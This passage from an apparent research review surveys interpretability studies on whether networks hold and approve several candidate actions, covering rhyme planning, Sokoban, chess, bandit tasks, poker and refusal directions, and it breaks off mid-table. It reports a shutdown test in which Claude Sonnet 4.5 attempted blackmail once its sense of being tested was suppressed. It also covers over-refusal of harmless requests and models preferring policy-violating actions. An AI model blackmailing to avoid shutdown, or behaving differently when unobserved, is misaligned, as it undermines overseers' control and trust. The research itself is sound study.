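A pool can contain a good candidate that the agent fails to select. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured part of the gap between the best candidate and the selected one, using AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks. They kept the same six finished outputs for each task and changed only the evaluator that chose among them. One evaluator had the initial instructions. The other had revised its checks while working on the task and could use tools to inspect the results, such as by reading a spreadsheet's cells rather than only its headings.

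The revised evaluator raised the pass rate by 4.6 percentage points. Both evaluators chose from the same outputs, so for at least 4.6 per cent of the tasks, the pool must have held a passing output that the initial evaluator did not select. The true share may be larger, because the revised evaluator also made mistakes. In one finance task, it treated a file's timestamp as a business date and selected a failing output.

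These were finished pieces of work, which an evaluator can inspect. A command that hasn't run has no results to inspect, so the gap could well be wider for single actions. This experiment doesn't measure that gap.

The method also partly solves the problem of the forced choice. Its selector always picks an output, but records whether the evidence supported that choice or whether it was a tie, an unresolved judgement or a fallback. The agent can still give an unsupported choice as its answer, but the program won't change the agent's working methods because of it. Similarly, an assistant that books a taxi that will arrive too late could record that the taxi was only the least bad option.

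### What agents have kept from older architectures

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a review with a cutoff of 26 July 2026, Fan and Lan (2026) looked for the control mechanisms of ten older architectures in 42 modern systems. They graded the deepest version they found of each mechanism on a scale from D0, a similar idea, to D4, a working mechanism that changes with experience. At D2, the system stores the relevant information explicitly. At D3, a defined event also makes the system act on that information.

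| Older mechanism | Deepest level | What modern systems have | What no reviewed system has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar's impasses | D4 | Error diagnosis, recovery, reversible branches and learning from failure | All of these joined in one process |
| Lasting intentions | D3 | Explicit goals and plans, and checks for straying from them | General rules for keeping, reconsidering, suspending and dropping an intention |
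| LIDA's broadcast | D4 | Limited working memory, competition and broadcast, and learned selection of which agents take part | Learning from results which content to broadcast |
| Hearsay-II's shared blackboard | D2 | Shared messages and partial results | A scheduler that picks the next step by the value of the partial solution |

The Soar result bears most directly on approval. When Soar reaches an impasse, such as a tie, it uses the type of impasse to set the problem for a substate. It protects the original state while it solves that problem, then stores the solution with the conditions that made it valid. Modern systems have these parts separately. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a way to recover, Shepherd lets an agent branch and undo, and Reflexion uses past failures to change later attempts. Fan and Lan found no system that links a typed impasse to a protected branch, a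 typed result and a safely stored rule. They warn that without this link an agent may act on a wrong diagnosis or reuse a lesson where it doesn't apply.

Turn-level best-of-N and Jiang and colleagues' harness have the same weakness, though they are not among the 42. A best-of-N selector can't report an impasse. The harness can, but it responds the same way whether nothing was eligible or the selector abstained. In Soar, by contrast, a lack of candidates and a tie between good ones lead to different subproblems.

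GraSP links choosing skills, checking them, repairing them and falling back on a planner. It checks conditions before and after each step, makes a limited number of repairs, and then plans again or switches to ReAct. Fan and Lan had expected this link to be missing too, until they found GraSP.

The review's gradings are provisional, because one person assigned them and nobody has yet tested whether a second would agree. Each level describes the deepest example Fan and Lan found, not how common such examples are. They don't claim that their search was complete or that the older mechanisms would improve performance. The finding about impasses therefore leaves open whether a system outside the 42 has the full process, and whether an agent would benefit from it.

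### Stages in the program and stages in the model

The selection step in turn-level best-of-N is visible in its code. Deleting the second candidate before the selector runs stops the agent from taking that action, unless another candidate is identical. The code doesn't show how the selector's network reaches its answer. The network might check each action against the task and then compare the ones that pass, or it might respond to some surface feature. Bhandari and colleagues found that the selectors tended to choose actions with longer commands. They interpret this as a preference for doing several things at once, but pass rates and choices alone can't rule out a preference for length.

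If a second model gives the verdict, it is also unclear whose approval the program records. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* suggests treating proposal and evaluation as parts of one agent if they are designed for each other, and as separate agents if each is useful alone. Sun and colleagues' judge fits the first description fairly well, so its verdict can count as the agent's own approval. A general-purpose selector such as Kimi-K3 is useful alone, so its verdict looks more like authorisation by a separate agent. However, its instructions here were written for this job only.

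A step missing from an agent's program may still occur inside the model. ReAct's program never compares actions, but its network might compare several before it writes one. In best-of-N, the generator has the same weights whether N is 1 or 4, and the program gets four candidates by sampling from it four times. N is a setting in the program, so it doesn't indicate how many actions the network represents in a single run.

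## Whether neural networks hold several candidate actions at once

Researchers have to examine a neural network's activations to find out whether a single run contains several candidate actions. To pass the plurality test, the network must both represent these candidates and treat them as acceptable. So far, experiments have produced much more evidence about the first requirement than about the second.

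### Two rhymes before the line begins

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

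A neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many correspond to a single concept, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features led to "rabbit", then tested their hypothesis by changing activations in the original model.

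They found that the model had prepared the ending at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to words that led up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated "green", which they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only if they did it at the line break.

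In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, it had rhymed a line about the moon's "gentle light" with "night", but after the researchers inserted "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Suppressing "rabbit" is like removing the selected option from a menu to see what the agent takes next. The result shows that "habit" was available, but the model had to end the line and had no equivalent of "do nothing", so it could have used "habit" as a last resort.

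When the researchers inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light", the model still wrote a line that led up to it. Nothing after the line break reliably blocked a word that broke the rhyme. A check could still happen earlier, when the sound features activate rhyming words, because inserting "green" bypassed that step. If so, "rabbit" and "habit" had both passed a test. But the sound may simply be associated with both words, without any test of whether they are acceptable. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a word that rhymes but is unacceptable for some other reason.

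Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and later studies disagree about how many models plan rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information to produce the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in models with as few as a billion weights, based partly on changing the rhyme by steering. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. The methods may explain part of the disagreement, since strong steering can change a rhyme even if the model doesn't normally use the information at that point. When a probe can read a rhyme in advance, that is evidence that the model has a plan, but not that it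 holds several at once.

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows competing candidates more clearly. The model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and had to suggest one further symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active alongside features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, its most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. The candidates here are diagnoses rather than actions, though each leads to a different question. In a case about a severe headache, features for meningitis symptoms were active even though meningitis was not especially likely, so a network can represent an alternative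 that it has little reason to act on.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a separate model of how the game works. The network runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move.

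The researchers trained probes to read, from the activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

Over successive ticks, the paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they changed when they would have caused problems. In one level, the initial plan was to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the plan was to push the box along a longer route. In another level, the plan for three ticks was to push two boxes to the same target, and then it changed for one of them. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted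 its later behaviour more accurately over the extra ticks.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

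| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random probe directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28 to 34% |
| A box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4 to 32% |

The internal plan therefore comes before the moves and helps to cause them. But the probes can't show whether the network holds rival routes for one box, because they give only one answer per square. Bush and colleagues found that the network extended several paths in parallel, but these were for different boxes, all of which the agent has to deliver. The probes were also trained on labels that recorded what the agent later did, so they can predict its behaviour, but no examples were labelled "acceptable but not used".

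In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a similar network without using probes. They found sets of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent movement in one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

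Because each direction has its own channels, two directions can be active on the same square. They don't always conflict, since one box may cross the square going right and another may later cross it going down. But Taufeeque and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which stronger pieces of path suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. This requires the network to represent conflicting pieces at the same time, at least briefly, much as Cisek proposed for competing movements in the brain.

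The network also has something close to a rejection mark. Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, which spread backwards along a path that runs into the obstacle and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form. But these values mark what is impossible, such as pushing a box through a wall. Their absence does not mean that a path has passed a test of acceptability, and the path may still lose to a stronger one.

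### A chess move the network works out but doesn't play

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves, but its policy network can propose a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues found that this network looks ahead internally in some positions. They took puzzles with one best line of play and changed each board slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the network gave a different answer. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for squares where pieces would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on the same version of the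 network.

Looking ahead along one line involves only one candidate for the next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide better evidence of two candidates. They converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, as though the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but below another move in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

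The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. It represented later moves in the correct line, and disturbing those representations reduced the probability that remained on the correct first move. So in a single run, the network computed how one move would continue but gave a higher probability to another. The rejected moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered it away from safe play, it recovered the correct move in 71.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles.

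This is good evidence that the network represented the unplayed move in some depth, but it doesn't show that the network had approved it. Converting a layer's activations into probabilities assigns one to every legal move, so some move always ranks first. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move at every intermediate layer the researchers display was a losing move, and only the final output ranked the correct move first.

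The network has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network preferred. But the researchers had to run the network again on each position to get these ratings, so the ratings don't show that the network compared the two moves in this way during the original run.

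### Words held ready for use

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory, the theory of consciousness behind LIDA. The researchers looked for concepts that a language model holds in a form it could put into words and use for different purposes, and studied them mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

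Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model might write now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which the second list changes with the first, and the average covers many tokens in a thousand texts. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write in the contexts included in the average.

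The researchers can also use the lens to replace one concept with another. Given "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote about a "coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the new plan changed the word before the rhyme as well.

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model a decision with two named options. The model had chosen A and then learned that the result had made it "happy" or "sad". They prompted it to consider two named strategies, repeating its choice or switching, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's answer. In this task, the lens showed something close to the selection and little sign of an approved set.

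Ambiguous inputs gave a similar result. The researchers blended the input codes for two countries. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other.

The model can represent several concepts at once when they don't compete. When asked to think about two things, it can represent both, even at the same token. While it read a list of unrelated words, about six were present across its middle layers at any time, though only one or two at a single layer. With a list of 80 related words, nearly all were present once the model had read only the first few.

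That last finding matters for the plurality test because the acceptable options in a decision are often related. If a researcher found "taxi", "courier" and "van" all active in an agent with a parcel to send, those three might be active only because they are forms of transport, and "post" might well be active too.

Telling a model to ignore a concept can make that concept active. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction, but less often than when they told the model to think about it.

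In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails in which an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. Just before the model began its reply, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. An experimenter who treated active concepts as approved actions would have wrongly concluded that the model approved of threats and murder. When the researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflected the model's recognition that the scenario was a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Those concepts had affected which action the model chose, even though they described the situation and did not mark any action as unacceptable.

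The lens can also miss candidates, because it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for less than 10 per cent of their variation. When a model reasons in writing, its candidates may be in the text, where it can settle on one over the course of many tokens.

### What an approval signal would have to do

A candidate may be active because it is associated with the context, predicted as the next output or still under evaluation. To show that a network approves candidates, researchers would have to find a further signal that marks several of them as acceptable, leaves out rejected ones and changes what the network can later select. None of these studies reports such a signal.

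The closest match in a language model is a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer". These features are active by default in conversations, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model didn't recognise. Sports features pushed it towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them and the model apologised. When the researchers activated the features that normally respond to known names, the model named a seemingly random sport.

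This mechanism affects whether the model answers, separately from the features that favour one sport over another. That makes it more like approval than preference. But it applies to answering as a whole, and doesn't mark tennis and basketball as acceptable answers and chess as unacceptable. The model included chess among the sports it named.

A researcher could look for a more specific signal in the carrot couplet by telling the model not to end the second line with an animal. "Rabbit", "habit" and "inhabit" might all be active at the line break, since all three rhyme. An approval signal would be on for "habit" and "inhabit" and off for "rabbit". It would stay that way even if a change of topic made the model prefer "inhabit" to "habit".

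The researcher would then switch the signal off for whichever word the model was going to use, without suppressing the features for the word itself. The model should then end the line with the other permitted word. Switching the signal on for "rabbit" should make that word available again, though the model might still prefer "habit". If the model wrote "rabbit" every time, the researcher would probably have found a signal for selection instead.

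## Whether a model's evaluation of actions can differ from what it does

Nobody has yet found a signal inside a network that marks several actions as acceptable. Researchers can still apply a rougher version of the separation test by asking a model about an action, or reading an evaluation from its activations, and comparing the result with what the model does. They have found mismatches in mazes, button-pressing games, poker and decisions about whether to refuse a request. Whether a mismatch shows that approval is separate from selection depends on what the researchers counted as the model's evaluation.

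### A key, a locked door and a goal

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a 9×9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text and a note of whether it had the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It then wrote out its reasoning and named one move (left, right, up or down). They analysed 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions.

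For each decision, the researchers estimated a probability q(s) and a value g(s) for each state s, where a state is the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used probes to estimate q(s), the model's belief that s was the current state. They estimated g(s) with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values that would explain an agent's choices.

If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent makes move a in state s, the expected value of the move is

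V(a) = Σ q(s) g(T(s, a))

where the sum runs over all states. The belief-action gap is

R = max V(a′) − V(a)

where a is the move the model made and a′ ranges over all four moves. In words, R is the expected value that the model gave up by not making the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values.

Okcu and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent might be in any of nine cells. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, which the researchers call R. An agent that knew its cell could choose the best move for that cell and expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. They call this difference I. The total expected regret of moving right is the sum of R and I.

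They calculated these quantities twice for each decision, once using the move they required the model to name before reasoning and once using the move it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |

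The gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, for states excluded from the probes' training data. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the model's moves closer to its beliefs and values, even though the beliefs they decode become less precise.

### What the fitted values can show

The researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, adjusting g until those moves became as probable as possible. They fitted one set of values to the moves the model made before reasoning and another to the moves it made after. R therefore may not measure how far the model departs from its own evaluation.

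If the probes were certain of the state, R would be zero whenever the model made the move that the fitted values ranked first, and positive only when the values failed to predict the move. On states held out from the fitting, the values predicted 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. R may therefore fall mainly because moves made after reasoning are easier to predict. R can't settle the separation test, because the fitted values are not an independent measure of what the model approved.

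Blurred beliefs can also lower R. If the probes spread the agent's position evenly over cells that call for different moves, all four moves have similar expected values, and R is small whatever the agent does. After reasoning, the probes identified the exact cell in 13.1 per cent of held-out cases, down from 34.8 per cent. In the table, I rises by about half as much as R falls. The position may only have become harder to read from the last few tokens of the reasoning. The grid showed the position exactly, so the model may have been as sure of it as before.

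A control experiment provides better evidence that the model had useful information it didn't act on. In a separate four-room grid, the researchers fitted values to the best moves computed by a planning program instead of to the model's own moves. Accuracy on test cases rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore contained enough information to tell good moves from bad ones. But the planner supplied the answers during fitting, so the result doesn't show that the model had ranked the moves this way itself.

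In three of the 13 decisions the researchers studied, the model tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly answered that the cell was blocked when they asked. They had chosen nine of the 13 because something went wrong, so these cases don't show how common the error is. They also asked about the walls in separate runs, and the model may not have used the same information when it moved. Even if it did, knowing that a cell is blocked is a belief about the grid, and it amounts to disapproval of the move only if something in the model treats blocked moves as unacceptable.

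### Changes of preference during reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tracked how 1,276 decisions formed. For each one, they interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points, added a phrase to make the model answer, and measured the probability of each move. The preferred action at any point is the most probable one, and the commitment point is the earliest point after which the preferred action no longer changes.

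The model changed its preference 6.0 times on average before the commitment point. The median decision reached that point 49 per cent of the way through the trace. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text settled on a move. The forced answers settled earlier in nearly all of these, by a median of 523 tokens.

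Every decision has a commitment point by definition, because any sequence of preferences has a last change. The point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, a 9 per cent chance of a later switch remained. In decisions that ended in "right", that move already had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with 0.14 for "up" in decisions that ended in "up". Decisions to go right also settled earliest.

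Changes in the model's factual beliefs explain few of the switches in its preferred move. The researchers asked the model six questions about its present state, such as whether there was a wall to its left, at many points during 46 decisions. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The preference switched from a good move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these.

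The model's preferred move can change while its description of the grid stays the same, which separates belief from preference. To separate approval from selection, the researchers would also have had to ask at each point which of the four moves were acceptable. An agent might regard "up" and "right" as equally good routes and switch between them six times without changing its mind about either.

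### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test what could change a decision, Okcu and colleagues then took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When they made the model answer, the move that the added reasoning had originally led to had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they had added. The move originally chosen for the prompt had an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

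A single sentence was often enough. The researchers inserted a remark that the correct move was the current runner-up.

| Probability of the eventual move before the remark | Share of cases in which the model switched to the runner-up |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The text therefore affects the decision, and a nearly settled preference can still change. But a sentence that calls a move "correct" may change both the model's approval of the move and its choice. Testing whether the two can differ would require a remark that changes only one of them, such as "going up would also be fine".

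Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited those at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a readout could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Steering these activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the most effective layer. These results cover only the edits the researchers tried, and the choice may depend on activations elsewhere, including those for the earlier text, which the model can still use.

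### Calculating the right answer and pressing another button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out what to do and then does something else. The task was a bandit problem. A player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own hidden average. Pressing the button that has done best so far brings in reward now, but another button might have a higher average.

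The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a language model from Google, to use a standard solution called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each button the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current step and n is how often the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the player should try every button before repeating one.

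The model wrote down the algorithm, calculated the scores and chose a button, in 64 games of 50 steps. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if its highest score belonged to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By that standard, 87 per cent of the rationales were correct. Yet among the correct ones, the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for this last figure.)

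In the published example, the model has pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the other buttons infinity, and writes that it will explore the others later. It then writes that green has the highest score, and presses green. The action follows from that conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts the scores, since infinity is higher than 1.47. A program that read only the scores would classify this as knowing without doing, even though the error was in the model's written evaluation, before it acted.

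Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found the same pattern in poker. Three language models played Texas hold'em and, under some prompts, had to state a decision on a labelled line before acting. The stated decision contradicted the action in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used a simple program to extract the decision from the free text, the apparent contradictions rose to 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Gemini, because the text often mentioned several actions, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program picked the wrong one.

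The larger problem was that the stated decision did not always follow from the reasoning. Haiku might estimate a 42 per cent chance of winning and note that it needed only 16.7 per cent to justify a call. It would then restate a rule that required it to raise in such a case, but announce that it would call because the hand was marginal. Such misapplications accounted for a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5 per cent of them were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

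Haiku's caution could reflect a standard that the rule leaves out, such as avoiding large bets on weak hands. If so, Haiku hasn't acted against its evaluation, because the rule was only part of it. The same could be true of Gemma's tendency to avoid untried buttons.

Schmied and colleagues also trained models on the bandit task with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of actions they chose after reasoning in writing. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model, Gemma2 2B, tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons in ten-button games. Both the 2B and 9B models lost less reward relative to the best policy. The researchers say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27B model and trained only the two smaller ones. A smaller gap might explain the better exploration and scores, but there could be other causes. Making the 27B model try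 every button once brought its performance close to UCB's without any training, so much of its difficulty seems to have come from leaving buttons untried.

Later studies suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the task. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar three-button test on two 7-billion-parameter models. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct action 41.6 per cent of the time, and a version trained to read research papers did so 50.3 per cent of the time. Pressing a button at random would match the reasoning a third of the time. The models' reasoning was correct in only 13.7 and 16.5 per cent of steps respectively, so these results cover a small part of their behaviour.

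*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. It took the share of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all needed a tool, the difference was 42.58 for the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. Reasoning seems to help models act on their judgements, though a difference near zero could also mean that the two kinds of mismatch were about equally common.

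### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, within a single run, a model can judge a request to be harmful without refusing it, or refuse it without judging it to be harmful.

The researchers studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat programs add a few formatting tokens after a user's request, so the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token, just before the reply. They put the activations for harmful requests that the models refused in one group and those for harmless requests that the models answered in another. Then they checked which group the activations were closer to when a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

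When the models wrongly refused a harmless request, their activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests, but their activations just before the reply resembled those for refused requests. So the models seemed to represent "How do I kill the lights in my room?" as harmless even though they refused it.

To test this causally, the researchers found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse. They then added a question that reversed the usual connection between harm and refusal. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer for a harmless request was therefore "No", a typical word of refusal.

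| Push applied to a harmless request | Usual effect on a direct request | Effect on the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "harmful" | More refusals | The answer tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Towards "refuse" | More refusals | The answer generally stays "No" |

The push towards refusal produced refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. If the two directions represented the same thing, both pushes should have had the same effect on that judgement. This is the clearest evidence that a model's evaluation of an action can be separated from what it does. The push towards "harmful" also caused refusals, which shows that the evaluation can affect the act. Refusal rates reached 94 per cent in Llama 3 but were much lower in the other two models.

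Other studies disagree about how distinct the two directions are. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the direction for harm at every layer. The model detected harm in its middle layers, and the change accompanying refusal was largest in late ones. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions were closely aligned where the researchers could estimate both, with cosines between 0.76 and 0.97 of the ceiling.

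The choice of examples may explain part of the conflict. When a model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all others, comparing refused with answered requests also compares harmful with harmless ones, so the resulting "refusal" direction will capture much of the difference in harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues' reversed question is stronger evidence than cosine similarity because it compares the directions' effects.

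Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal with a broader moral judgement, approval or disapproval. At the token just before the reply, the cosine between the directions for refusal and moral judgement was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Activations at that token vary in so few independent ways that chance could produce cosines of 0.4 to 0.5, so the low values are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they appear, especially for Qwen. Experiments that swapped activations between requests in OLMo-3 suggested that refusal depended on whether the request seemed harmful and made little use of the model's broader moral judgement.

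All of this work looks at how a model judges the request, and the results show that this judgement can differ from what the model does. They don't show that the model approves of a set of possible replies, because a model could represent a request as harmless without representing both answering and declining as acceptable.

### Judging an action forbidden and preferring it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an agent's decision in *Says Block, Still Acts*. They gave three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model had to label a proposed action "ALLOW" or "BLOCK", and in the other it had to choose among several tool calls. The main scenarios included an action that would work but violated a stated policy, for example because someone hadn't consented. In some cases the model labelled this action "BLOCK"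 but still scored it higher than the alternatives.

The researchers trained a probe on the labelling task, and it could still distinguish permitted from forbidden actions when the model was choosing a tool. They then tested whether this information controlled the choice. They found one direction that moved the label towards "BLOCK" and another that moved the choice away from the forbidden action. When they applied each to the choice with equal strength, the labelling direction had 1.0 to 3.6 per cent of the other direction's effect.

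The two directions came from different prompts, and a direction found with one prompt may not transfer to the other. Chen and colleagues therefore also put the label and the choice in one continuous text. They pushed the activations strongly towards "BLOCK" just before the label and kept the written label fixed at "BLOCK". The push affected the later choice no more than a random push did.

With the label fixed, the judgement could not affect the choice through the written word. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the label with those from a version of the scenario with a different policy. When Mistral then wrote its own label, its choice barely changed if the label stayed the same but shifted strongly if the label changed. In Mistral, at least, the written verdict seems to affect the choice, while the internal leaning behind it seems to have little separate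 influence.

The labels also concern whether an action is authorised, so a model can correctly label an action "BLOCK" and still approve of it. This matters for safety because the model may take an action it has correctly labelled "BLOCK". But that would show that the model selected an action it didn't approve of only if it had adopted the policy as its own standard.

### Accepting an answer and producing it

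Related research compares what a model writes with what it accepts as a judge. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts with a simple version of this comparison. The model answers one prompt, then judges in response to a second prompt whether that answer is correct. It is consistent if it judges the answer correct.

Models sometimes reject their own outputs when asked to evaluate them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared ten models' outputs with their later evaluations of those outputs in 3,951 cases and found that agreement varied with the model and the type of test. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model produced an example to fit a list of attributes and then denied that the example had them all. The researchers corrected the scores for chance, because a model that guesses will agree with itself half the time on a yes-or-no question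 and less often on a question with more options.

Testing only the answer a model gives misses most of the answers it would accept, so *RankAlign* (2025) proposes comparing the generator with the validator across all candidate answers. But *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains that their scores should differ even in a consistent model. The validator scores each answer separately and can accept many, while the generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among them.

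Suppose a model judges ways of sending the parcel as follows:

| Option | Probability that the validator accepts it | Probability that the generator names it |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle courier | 1 | 0.75 |
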